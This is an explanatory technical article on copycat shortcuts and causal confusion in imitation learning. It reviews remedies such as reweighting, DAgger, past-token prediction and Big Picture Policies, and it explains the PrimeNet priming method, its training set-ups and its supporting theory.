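The version that used rewards found the right factors within tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. But a developer who has only recordings can't carry out the third step. The method also needs inputs that separate neatly into factors. For video games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered scores even when there was no misleading cue.

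In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed an adversarial method that needs only the recordings, because it assumes that the previous action is the cue to remove. An encoder network turns the recent observations into a list of numbers, and a second network computes the next action from that list. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the same list, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

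Removing all information about the previous action would discard information useful for predicting the next one, since the two are usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. While the car waits at a red light, the next action is "brake", which already suggests that the previous one was too, so hiding the previous action does little to reduce the adversary's accuracy. Hiding it has more effect when the light turns green, because the next action is then "accelerate" and no longer suggests that the previous one was "brake". The full method also limits how much information the list can carry.

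On Hopper, the adversary alone more than doubled the reward, while the error on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold. A developer who chose between policies by that error would have picked the worse one. The method requires the developer to know the cue in advance and to balance three networks with competing objectives. Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement when the input was camera images.

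Their 2021 method is simpler and does work on images. They train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Its error is large when the expert changes action, so they use that error to weight those frames more heavily in ordinary behavioral cloning. This raises the loss of a policy that copies the previous action. The extra step took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset.

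In the CARLA driving simulator, the reweighted policy only matched one that saw a single frame plus the car's speed. When Wen and colleagues withheld the speed, so that the policy had to work it out from past frames, reweighting clearly beat both the single-frame policy and ordinary training with history. When the weights were too large, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. A wrongly recorded action could also receive a large weight because it looks like a change of action.

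Bansal and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy, history dropout, which blanks out past observations at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on them, but this also removes useful history. In the 2020 tests, it earned less reward than ordinary training with history on five of the six robots. Wen and colleagues suggest that history dropout is better suited to its original setting, where a single input number contained the cue, than to one where many inputs reveal it together.

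DAgger gets the missing examples from the expert. The developer runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. If the car stands still at a green light, the expert labels that frame "accelerate". With 1,000 labels, or 500,000 for a humanoid robot, DAgger beat the adversarial method on all six robots in the 2020 tests. In CARLA, however, DAgger with 120,000 labels completed fewer drives than reweighting did. The expert's time is expensive, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a partly trained policy gets into.

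### Is the problem about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis of causal confusion. It argues that the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe all the relevant variables, so no hidden cause was misleading them. It attributes the problem to feedback, in which the policy relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well, and its own actions then lead it into states that the training data does not cover.

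In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that, under either name, each instance of the problem has needed its own fix, and that the one general option, asking the expert, is expensive. They also found a case that more data would not fix, in which a small correction module adjusts the actions of a large robot model and learns from moments when a human operator takes over. The module is trained to predict the operator's action minus the model's action. If it receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then it has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of corrections.

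Guo and colleagues proved that this training problem is equivalent to ordinary behavioral cloning. They address it by withholding the model's action from the module. When inserting a real plug into a socket, their system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

### Action chunks and past-token prediction

Many recent robot policies predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions instead of only the next one. Copying should help less with a chunk, because the previous action is a poor predictor of what the expert will do dozens of steps later. Many of these policies are also diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise step by step until a plausible sequence of actions remains.

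*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether such policies still copy by predicting each action from the one before it, nearly the same check that Wen and colleagues used. The actions of older policies, which output an action directly, were more predictable than the expert's. Those of diffusion policies were far less predictable, which Torne and colleagues interpret as a sign that these policies use the past too little. The check alone can't establish this, because jerky movement from any cause would also make actions harder to predict.

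The proposed remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones. When the robot is running, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. Unlike the adversarial method, which removes information about the previous action, past-token prediction forces the policy to keep it. Average success on four real-robot tasks that require memory was 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that received the history without the extra training objective scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

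To save computing time, Torne and colleagues also train the image encoder on short histories and then freeze it. Later studies disagree about its effect. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing contributed to the method's success on some tasks. In a different experiment, described next, freezing lowered the score of a plain history policy from 55.5% to 43.5%.

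### Big Picture Policies

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with a simulated robot that enters the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change every time. The policy has to remember how many digits it has entered. They trained a classifier to read this number from the policy's internal features, first on expert recordings and then on the policy's own runs. The classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs as on the expert recordings when the policy predicted chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high when it predicted chunks of 50. Longer chunks therefore reduced the reliance on misleading cues but did not remove it. Training on chunks of 50 helped even when the robot carried out only 10 actions before predicting again.

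They then trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is the information the policy needs. Its accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate, measured here as the share of digits entered correctly, fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

Big Picture Policies (BPP) replaces the full history with a few key frames. For each task, a person writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drawer is open. A vision-language model answers the question from the camera image about once a second. Whenever the answer changes to yes, the system saves that frame, and it gives the policy the saved frames along with the current one. As a result, the policy gets much the same input whether the robot grasps an object on the first try or after two misses.

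The table gives results on real robots. "Plain history" means a fixed number of evenly spaced past frames.

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
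| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The puzzle scores include partial credit; BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 attempts. With plain history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Past-token prediction did not help with the drawers, probably because the arm pulls away the same way after finding a drawer empty as after a failed grasp, so past actions don't distinguish the two cases.

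BPP depends on someone knowing which events matter, and on the vision-language model recognising them. The model took 3 to 5 seconds to respond, which caused some failures in the mug task. It also sometimes misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful one.

Policies trained on plain history can do much better than they did in these tests. On a different robot, Agarwal and colleagues achieved high success on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and 92 frames of history, using a network that processes each past frame separately. They also found that training on a mixture of short and long histories raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when demonstrations were scarce.

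However, with few demonstrations and a more common network design, longer histories still lowered both the validation error and the success rate on one task. This comparison comes from a single training run. On two tasks that required memory, when policies with long histories failed, it was usually because they mishandled the object and seldom because they forgot where to return it, so copying may not be the main cause of such failures.

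### Missing histories or a biased optimiser

Mark and colleagues conclude that the root cause is poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrators who make few mistakes record only a small part of what a robot will encounter. Two results fit this view. An encoder trained on the true button count got the count right on expert histories but not on others. On the mug task, plain history caught up with BPP when they added enough demonstrations, although the first additions made it worse.

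Wen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on priming, attribute the copying to optimisation. Both copying and the intended rule fit the recordings, and training produces copying because it is simpler. The best evidence comes from their 2021 driving test without the speed input. The reweighted policy had a lower error on the training recordings than the ordinary one, even when every frame counted equally. Ordinary training is meant to minimise this equally weighted error, so it had missed a better solution that the same network could represent. Poor coverage can't explain this, since both policies learned from the same recordings. Changing the chunk length or network design also changes the outcome without adding new histories.

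The button-count experiment does not rule out an optimisation bias either. The encoder may have learned to guess the count from an incidental pattern in the expert's movements. If so, the extra objective only gave it a second label to learn by a shortcut.

Coverage and optimisation probably both matter, in different situations. Some of BPP's failures in the drawer task happened when the robot dropped the keys inside a drawer. No demonstration included this, so the policy had no example of a recovery to learn from, however well it was optimised. Driving recordings do include red lights turning green, but so rarely that a policy can fit almost everything else by copying the previous action. Priming is aimed at cases like the traffic light. It leaves the recordings unchanged and gives the policy a rough estimate of the right action, computed from the most recent frame alone.

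## Building and training a primed network

Priming is ordinary supervised learning plus a cue about which part of the input is most likely to matter. Wen and colleagues compare the developer to a parent at the zoo who says "zebra" and points at the animal and its stripes. A child who only hears the word might attach it to the enclosure, or to any large animal that looks like a horse. A network trained only on labelled photographs faces the same ambiguity.

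The developer writes one rule, k, that extracts the key input k(x) from a full input x. The same rule covers the whole task, so nobody has to mark the key input in each example by hand. For a photograph, k(x) might be a crop around the most prominent object, and for a car, the latest camera frame. PrimeNet, the network that uses this rule, has two modules. The priming module uses only k(x) to make a rough estimate of the answer, called the priming variable ζ. The main module then computes the final answer from ζ and x.

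PrimeNet takes its name from priming in psychology, where something a person has just seen or heard influences their next response without their intending it. Wen and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, found no such effect in 120 people. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, report that none of 52 independent replications in this field found a significant effect in the original direction. PrimeNet's method does not depend on this research.

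### The procedure

1. Write the rule k and run it on every training input.
2. Build the priming module g, with parameters φ. Its output must have the same form as the answer, such as a score for each class or a number for each control of a car. Compute ζ = g_φ(k(x)).
3. Build the main module f, with parameters θ. This can be a standard network for the task, with one layer widened to take ζ as an extra input. Compute ŷ = f_θ(x, ζ), where ŷ is the final answer.
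4. Train both modules on the same labels.
5. In use, compute k(x), ζ and ŷ in the same way for every new input.

With n training examples, inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training looks for the parameters

φ* = argmin_φ (1/n) Σᵢ l(g_φ(k(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

θ* = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ l(f_θ(xᵢ, ζᵢ), yᵢ)

Here l is the usual loss for the task, and argmin means the parameter values that make the average loss smallest. A training program can handle both at once by minimising a single sum:

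loss = l(ζ, y) + l(f_θ(x, sg(ζ)), y)

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, a function built into most deep-learning libraries. It passes ζ on unchanged, but the program treats ζ as a constant when it computes the gradient of the main module's loss. If the modules are separate networks, each loss then adjusts only its own module.

For example, suppose the main module's final layer adds ζ to the scores it computes from the full photograph, which shows a cow on sand. From the crop, the priming module gives "cow" 3.0 and "camel" 1.0. From the full photograph, the main module gives "cow" 0.5 and "camel" 1.5, because the camels in the training data mostly stood on sand. The totals are 3.5 and 2.5, so the network answers "cow". If the animal is blurred and ζ is only 1.2 for "cow" and 1.0 for "camel", the totals are 1.7 and 2.5, and the network answers "camel" because of the sand.

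The developer can't drop ζ after training, because the main module was trained with it. The developer therefore has to supply a key input for every new input and run both modules.

### Why the network has this form

Instead of a finished estimate, the priming module could pass on a hidden representation, the internal numbers from which it computes that estimate. Wen and colleagues tried this with an early and a late layer. Both worked worse than the finished estimate, and the early layer worked worst. They conclude that shallower features make a less effective shortcut. This fits the idea of availability, since the main module would first have to learn how to turn many numbers into an answer, which the finished estimate already is, and could learn the spurious cue in the meantime. The estimate ζ is also easy to inspect, because the developer can compare it with the labels, or overwrite it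 by hand and watch how the final answer changes.

The network still receives the full input because a key input leaves out information. The latest frame can miss a hidden pedestrian, and a crop removes useful background. When Wen and colleagues gave both modules only the key input, the driving policy did about as badly as one trained on single frames. Averaging the outputs of two models, one for the full input and one for the key input, would keep the missing information but always give both models the same weight, whereas the main module can learn when to correct ζ. However, the main module can still represent the old shortcut, so priming makes the shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

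Where ζ enters the main module matters little. In the driving task, Wen and colleagues tried joining it to the input images, the output of the image network, or the second-to-last layer, and got similar results. Joining it late is more practical because it leaves a standard image network unchanged and lets the two modules process their inputs in parallel.

The stop-gradient prevents the main module's loss from adjusting the priming module, so ζ remains an estimate of the answer. In the driving task, removing the stop-gradient lowered the share of completed drives from 49.3% to 44.4%, and more cars ran out of time, a typical symptom of copying. Wen and colleagues attribute this to information that leaks back during training. The priming module never receives past frames, so the leak can't put them into ζ, but it can change what the module learns. For example, a main module that already copies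 the previous action needs only a correction to that action, so its loss could pull ζ away from a complete estimate.

The case for training the modules together is weaker. With separate networks and a stop-gradient, the priming module learns the same way whether or not the main module trains beside it. In joint training, ζ starts out useless and improves while the main module learns, whereas training the priming module first gives the main module the best ζ from the start. This two-stage version completed 47.3% of drives and had more collisions. Wen and colleagues suspect that the main module then copies ζ and neglects the earlier frames. A finished priming module may also fit its training examples better than new ones, which would teach the main module to rely on it too much.

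However, a difference of two percentage points is smaller than the spread between training runs. Joint training is simpler because it takes a single run, but a developer who already has a good model for the key input could reasonably try that model as the priming module.

### Three published set-ups

Wen and colleagues applied priming to animal photographs, driving in the CARLA simulator, and robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

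| | Animal photographs | Simulated driving | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | Whole photograph | Last 7 frames | Last 2 states |
| Key input | Crop around the most prominent object | Latest frame | Latest state |
| ζ | Scores for 10 animals | Steering and acceleration | Robot's action |
| Networks | One ResNet-18 for both modules | ResNet-34 driving networks | Small fully connected networks |
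| Where ζ enters | Before the final layer | At the second-to-last layer | After the main module's own output, before one more layer |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Squared error |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 (0.00001 for Hopper) |
| Batch size | 128 | 160 | 64 |
| Training length | 200 epochs | Until the learning rate falls to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 epochs |

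The photographs come from NICO, a collection that labels both the animal and its surroundings. A program called BASNet finds the most prominent object in each photograph, and Wen and colleagues crop the photograph to it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report in *Boundary-Aware Segmentation Network for Mobile and Web Applications* that BASNet processes over 70 images per second on one graphics processor, so it adds little delay. BASNet learned to outline objects from images that came with the correct outlines, although Wen and colleagues call it unsupervised. The animal photographs need no extra labels only because outlines already existed for other pictures. A developer working with an unusual kind of image may have no such program.

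The same ResNet-18 processes the crop and the whole photograph. The priming module turns the crop's features into ten scores, which pass through a ReLU. The main module's final layer receives the ReLU's output and the features of the whole photograph. The learning rate drops to a fifth of its value at epochs 80, 120 and 160.

Sharing one network saves memory, but both losses then adjust the same parameters, even with a stop-gradient at ζ. Wen and colleagues specify the stop-gradient for the driving and robot experiments but don't mention it for the photographs, so anyone who rebuilds that version has to decide whether to include it.

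The driving recordings come from CARLA100, a 100-hour dataset that Codevilla collected with an automatic driver. The main module receives the seven frames stacked as one image with extra colour channels. Neither module receives the car's speed. The network outputs acceleration as a single number from −1 to 1, with negative values for braking. This worked better than separate outputs for throttle and brake, both for PrimeNet and for nearly all the methods Wen and colleagues compared it with. The learning rate drops to a tenth of its current value whenever the loss stops falling for 5,000 steps.

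Several other measures are part of this set-up, and they apply to the unprimed policies too:

- The image networks start from ImageNet pretraining.
- The recordings include noise in 10% of the expert's actions, and views from two side cameras as well as the front one. Both give the policy examples of situations slightly off the expert's course.
- The network also learns to predict the car's speed from its image features. Codevilla introduced this against the inertia problem, so that the features would reflect visible signs of speed such as free space and traffic lights.

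A developer who adds priming to a plainer driving policy should not expect the same scores.

The robot tasks need the fewest resources to reproduce. Wen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the joint velocities, so the latest state shows only roughly how the robot is moving. The previous state helps the main module estimate the motion. The expert was a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and it supplied 20,000 samples for Hopper and 10,000 for Ant, a four-legged robot. The paper reports results for a third robot, HalfCheetah, but gives a sample count for Walker2D instead. It also describes two-layer networks in the main text but three-layer networks in the appendix, so reproducing the setup exactly takes some guesswork.

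### Choosing a key input

The rest of PrimeNet uses standard parts, so most of the judgement goes into the rule k. It should meet four conditions:

- The key input should predict the answer fairly well alone. The accuracy of ζ measures this directly, and the developer can compare it with guessing and with an ordinary model given the full input.
- It should not contain the shortcut.
- It need not be complete. The latest frame worked as a key input even though it doesn't show the car's speed, because the main module can recover that from earlier frames.
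- The rule has to work wherever the model will be used. A program that finds animals in meadows but misses them in snow will produce a poor ζ just where the model needs a good one.

The rule can be any computation on the input, and cropping is not always suitable. When the colour of a handwritten digit is the spurious cue, for example, converting the image to grey removes the cue, while any crop of the digit keeps it.

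A rectangular crop of a cow includes the grass between its legs, so if Wen and colleagues used rectangles, their crops were not free of background, as they describe them. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, use a stricter method. They outline every object with a modern segmentation model, paint everything outside one outline grey, and then crop and enlarge what remains. On Waterbirds, existing classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy on such images without further training.

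Choosing the right outline among many is still difficult. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two selection rules, but one uses the correct label, which nobody has in practice. They included it only to measure how much good outlines could help. A saliency program such as BASNet can also pick out the wrong object, because the most prominent object in a photograph labelled "horse" may be the rider.

Even a perfect outline doesn't guarantee that the cue is gone. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections and blanked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them. A ResNet-50 could still tell which collection an image came from with 98.96% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. It reached 88.63% from thin outlines of the organs and other structures alone. The cue is therefore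 still present, though Dack and Dai did not test whether a diagnostic model would use it. Most people would choose the heart and lungs as the key input for pneumonia. The priming module could then guess the disease from the collection, much as the pneumonia model described earlier did from the hospital, and pass the shortcut to the main module through ζ in the form easiest to use.

A similar problem can arise in driving. Codevilla observed the inertia problem in a policy that received a single image and the car's measured speed. The policy had learned to link low speed with not accelerating. A key input made of the latest frame and the measured speed would therefore contain the copycat cue, even without past frames. A developer could give the speed only to the main module, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

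A developer can check a key input for the cue by training a small model to predict the cue from it. The check has to hold the label fixed, because if 95% of cows stand on grass, a model can guess "grass" from a clean crop by recognising the cow. The developer should therefore use only crops of cows and test whether the model can separate those taken on grass from those taken on sand. For driving, the developer would use only frames in which the expert accelerates and test whether the model can predict if the previous action was to brake.

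The small model will inevitably have some success, since a car at a stop line under a green light has probably just been waiting. High accuracy is a warning, especially if the model reaches it after little training, because that suggests the cue is highly available. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen key input can make a model worse. If every candidate either fails this check or contains little information about the answer, the developer should use a different remedy.

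## Why a feature that adds no information changes what is learned

Wen and colleagues argue that the feature ζ changes which of the possible solutions training reaches. They accept that ζ adds no information, because the priming module computes it from the input and the main module could do the same. They also accept that the primed network can still represent every old shortcut, because it can give ζ a weight of zero and answer from the rest of the input as before.

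No computation on x can increase the information that x carries about the label, a result known as the data processing inequality. But this result assumes that whoever uses x has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message that contains an opponent's plans. The message is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it, so decryption can "create usable information" without adding any in the classical sense. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, without human data. It plays better than any person, even though it learned almost nothing by the classical measures.

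A computation can also make information harder to use. Whitening replaces the input features with uncorrelated combinations of them that have equal variance. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) proves that if there are at least as many features as examples, and the developer whitens the training and test inputs together, the model's predictions on the test inputs contain no information about their true labels.

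So a limited learner can benefit from ζ, but that alone doesn't explain why it would use ζ rather than a spurious cue that is also easy to use. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure of what a limited learner can extract from data doesn't guarantee success on out-of-distribution tasks.

### The logistic example with a priming variable

Adding ζ to the earlier logistic example shows how it can compete with the cue. The example has a perfect core feature and a cue of size 3 that agrees with the label 95% of the time. Here ζ is +4 or −4 and agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and its errors are independent of the cue's.

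At the first step, the average of label × ζ is 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2, so ζ gets a weight of 1.6. The core feature and the cue get the same weights as they did without ζ, 0.5 and 1.35. A conflicting example with label +1 and a correct ζ now scores 0.5 − 4.05 + 6.4 = 2.85, compared with −3.55 in the unprimed model. An aligned example with label +1 and a wrong ζ scores 0.5 + 4.05 − 6.4 = −1.85, so the model misclassifies it. The table also shows the second step.

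| Cue | ζ | Share of examples | Primed, step 1 | Primed, step 2 | Unprimed, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 10.95 | 10.36 | 4.26 |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | −1.85 | 0.27 | 4.26 |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 2.85 | 0.91 | −3.14 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | −9.95 | −9.18 | −3.14 |

After one step, the primed model is right on 90% of the training examples, fewer than the unprimed model's 95%. After two steps, it is right on 99.5% and fails only where the cue and ζ are both wrong. If a developer then used both models on data where the cue is wrong 95% of the time and ζ is still right 90% of the time, the primed model would be right on 90.5% of examples and the unprimed model on 5%.

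The primed model does better on conflicting examples here because ζ outweighs the cue, not because priming weakens the cue. The cue's first-step weight is 1.35 with or without ζ, and it rises to 1.57 at the second step because the cue helps to correct ζ's errors.

That depends on the size of ζ as well as its accuracy. With a size of 2 and the same 90% accuracy, ζ would add only 1.6 to the score, and a conflicting example with a correct ζ would still score −1.95. Doubling ζ changes the answer without adding information. The errors in ζ must also be independent of the cue. If ζ always had the same sign as the cue, as it might when the key input contains the cue, a conflicting example would score −10.75 after one step, far worse than without priming.

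The example only illustrates the effect, with numbers chosen to make it visible. It also stops early, which makes priming look better than it should. The unprimed model gets every example right by step 23, whereas the primed one needs longer to correct the last 0.5%. The head start matters most when that slow correction fails, for example because the network memorises the conflicting examples or sees hardly any of them.

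### Proposition 3.1 and Theorem J.1

A deep network can combine its inputs in far more complicated ways than a weighted sum, so it isn't obvious that it would learn a simple use of ζ. Wen and colleagues base their argument on *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which shows that early in training, a two-layer network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model trained on the same inputs.

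When examples have a large number d of independent coordinates of similar size, x · x′/d is close to 0 for two different examples x and x′, while x · x/d and x′ · x′/d are close to 1. The average neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the output for another, depends only on these three numbers. They vary so little that the kernel is almost a linear function of x · x′, as it would be for a linear model.

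The network's width only has to be somewhat larger than d for the result to hold. But the result applies only to data drawn the same way as the training data, and Hu and colleagues warn that the network and the linear model may differ a great deal on inputs that are rare in such data.

Proposition 3.1 of Wen and colleagues extends the result to shifted data. Suppose two functions, h and s, both fit the training data well but disagree on the shifted data, and h is linear in the input. At some point in training, a very wide network will fit the training data and follow h rather than s on the shifted data.

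Theorem J.1 is the precise version. Let h(x) = x · β* be the best linear fit, and let n be the number of training examples. Write ‖a − b‖ for the root-mean-square difference between two functions, with "in" for the training distribution and "out" for the shifted one. The main assumptions are

‖y − h‖_in ≤ ε and ‖y − s‖_in ≤ ε

‖s − h‖_out ≥ c

for some constant c above zero. The network's width must be at least of order d^(1+α), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/4. After about d^(1+α/3) steps, the trained model f then satisfies, with high probability,

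‖f − y‖_in ≤ ε + Cδ

‖f − h‖_out ≤ Cδ

‖f − s‖_out ≥ c′

where δ = d^(−α/3) + √(d/n), and C and c′ are constants. Here f is a model trained with the neural tangent kernel, which stands in for the very wide network.

The proof has three lemmas:

1. On the training inputs, the kernel model and a linear model trained for the same number of steps make nearly the same predictions. Both predictions have an exact formula in terms of their kernels, and the two kernels are close.
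2. The same holds on the shifted inputs. This is the new part, and it needs a bound on the kernel between shifted and training inputs.
3. By this stage, the linear model has come close to h on both kinds of data.

The kernel model is therefore close on the shifted data to the linear model, which is close to h. Since h is far from s there, the kernel model must be far from s too.

### From the theorem to priming

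Probably no weighted sum of pixel values can tell animals in photographs apart well, so the theorem's h may not exist. Adding ζ to the input supplies such an h, because "answer ζ" is a linear rule and already roughly correct. Wen and colleagues conclude in a remark that ζ will draw the network towards solutions that rely on the key input. They don't prove this step, and a proof would face several obstacles.

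The theorem assumes that the inputs, once rescaled, have independent coordinates. For continuous inputs, this assumption fails when ζ is part of the input, because x determines ζ. If ζ is a linear function of x, the rescaling is impossible.

It also assumes that the training and shifted data have the same covariance, meaning that each pair of features varies together in the same way in both. Shortcuts usually fail because the covariance changes. In the logistic example, the covariance of the core feature and the cue is 2.7 in training and −2.7 on data where the cue is wrong 95% of the time.

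Equal covariance has a further consequence. If h₁ and h₂ are both linear, with weights β₁ and β₂, and the inputs average zero as the theorem requires, their mean squared difference is

(β₁ − β₂) · Σ(β₁ − β₂)

where Σ is the covariance. Since Σ is the same for both kinds of data, two linear rules that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree on the shifted data. The theorem's conditions therefore rule out a linear shortcut that competes with a linear intended solution. After priming, that can be exactly the contest that matters. The rule "answer ζ" is linear, but adding it doesn't make an old linear shortcut any less linear. The logistic example covers this contest and the theorem doesn't.

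Timing raises another difficulty. The theorem describes an early phase of training with fixed inputs, but in joint training ζ changes throughout that phase.

The error bound is weak too. Because α is below 1/4, the term d^(−α/3) shrinks more slowly than d^(−1/12). With a million inputs, d^(−1/12) is still 0.32, while the labels have a size of about 1. The bound also has an unspecified constant factor. The theorem gives a reason to expect a bias towards linear solutions, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular ζ will overcome a particular shortcut.

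### Priming with the wrong function

Wen and colleagues tested the proposition on a problem with a single number x as input. They defined two functions:

f₁(x) = 1.5x⁵ + 2x

f₂(x) = 1.5x⁴ + 2x

The training set had 1,000 values of x between 0 and 1. All its labels came from f₁, with random noise of about 0.1 added. The two functions differ by a root-mean-square of 0.07 on this range, which is less than the noise, but by about 9.3 between 1 and 2.

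The researchers trained the same small network three times, with ζ set to 0, x⁴ or x⁵. All three fitted the training range about equally well. The table gives their root-mean-square errors for x between 1 and 2.

| ζ | Error against f₁, the source of the labels | Error against f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unprimed) | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| x⁴ | 9.06 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.08 |

The network followed the right function far outside its training range when the prime was x⁵, but followed the wrong one almost as closely when the prime was x⁴, although every label came from f₁. The labels could do little to correct this because the best fit to f₁ using only a constant, x and x⁴ (roughly 1.6x⁴ + 1.8x) differs from f₁ by about 0.02 on the training range, a fifth of the noise. A prime that works in training but fails elsewhere can therefore cause a network to learn the wrong function without any sign in the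 training error.

This experiment is clear evidence that ζ can determine what a network learns, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because it falls outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns inputs with very many coordinates, and this network's inputs had two, x and ζ. The test data also differed from the training data, with x averaging 1.5 instead of 0.5 and ζ varying far more.

### Supplying the nonlinear part

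Another theory fits this experiment better. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that outside the range of its training data, the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Such a network can fit a curve where it has examples, but it continues in a straight line beyond them. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) reports the same behaviour for eight ReLU units trained on x² between 0 and 1.

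The unprimed result above looks like straight-line extrapolation. A line that leaves f₁ at x = 1 with a slope of 4 would have errors of 18.2 against f₁ and 9.0 against f₂, close to the reported 18.1 and 8.8. Once ζ = x⁵ is an input, f₁ is a weighted sum of ζ and x, so extrapolating linearly in those inputs gives the right answer.

Xu and colleagues used the same idea to predict how objects move under gravity. The inputs were each object's mass, position and velocity. The pull between two objects depends on these in a nonlinear way, and the network predicted poorly for unseen masses and distances. The researchers then computed

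m_v(x_v − x_u)/‖x_v − x_u‖³

for each pair of objects u and v, where m is mass and x is position, and supplied it as an extra input. They note that these features "do not add information". Predictions within the training range improved less than those outside it, where the gain was large.

The comparison with priming has limits. In both cases a person supplied a formula that remained correct outside the training range, whereas PrimeNet has to learn ζ from examples. Its priming module is also a network, so its estimate may be wrong on unfamiliar key inputs. Many shortcuts also don't involve extreme inputs. For example, a cow on sand combines a familiar animal with a familiar background.

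Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training data and the data covers every direction from the origin. Spurious correlations can break this condition by leaving some combinations of features out of the data, for example when every camel appears in a desert. The theorem then doesn't guarantee the right answer or predict which wrong answer the network will learn.

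Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the straight-line proof covers only ReLU units. They also tested a network with GELU units, which are smoother and flatten out on one side, but its error still grew without limit on both sides. *Extrapolating from neural network models* warns that adding irrelevant features can make the results worse.

### Rescaled inputs and unlimited data

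All these experiments used limited training data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) tested whether enough data would make the form of the input unimportant for robot policies. Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks with programs that demonstrate each one. The programs imitate features of human demonstrations, such as smooth movement, varied strategies and occasional mistakes, and run fast enough to supply new data throughout training. In the unlimited-data experiments, they replaced the training set with 25,000 new demonstrations every 100,000 training steps.

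One experiment changed only the scale of the inputs, which included object positions and joint angles. The researchers compared four versions:

- scales chosen by hand
- every input standardised to the same range
- standardised inputs with the position coordinates multiplied by 0.1
- standardised inputs with the position coordinates multiplied by 10

All four versions contained the same information, because each could be converted exactly into any other. Their training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable on both tasks tested, moving two blocks and moving a Tower of Hanoi disk, but their success rates differed substantially.

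Park and Levine suspected that the policies behaved differently in states that the demonstrations didn't cover. They ran each policy on the disk task and had the demonstration program make a new plan from every state the policy reached. The difference between the policy's action and the program's action correlated with success more closely than the validation error did. This measure is imperfect because a state can have several good actions and the program picks only one.

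This independently supports the central claim about priming, that the form of an input can change what a network learns even when its information stays the same. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 is the same kind of change as enlarging ζ in the logistic example. However, the study did not test a priming variable, and most of its results are averages over only two training runs.

In a second experiment, Park and Levine added information by giving some policies the previous 24 states as well as the current one, again with unlimited new data. These policies predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately but could perform worse when they controlled the robot. Overfitting can't explain this, because the data was unlimited. The copycat shortcut could explain it, but so could the larger input, since there are more ways it can be unfamiliar to the policy. Park and Levine leave the question open.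 Unlimited demonstrations can also still include too few of the states that a policy reaches through its own mistakes.

Giving a policy older information sometimes helped. On a task with a single block, a policy that chose each action from the current state almost always failed. A policy that was given the state from a randomly chosen zero to nine steps earlier did well, though not as well as one that planned 25 actions at a time.

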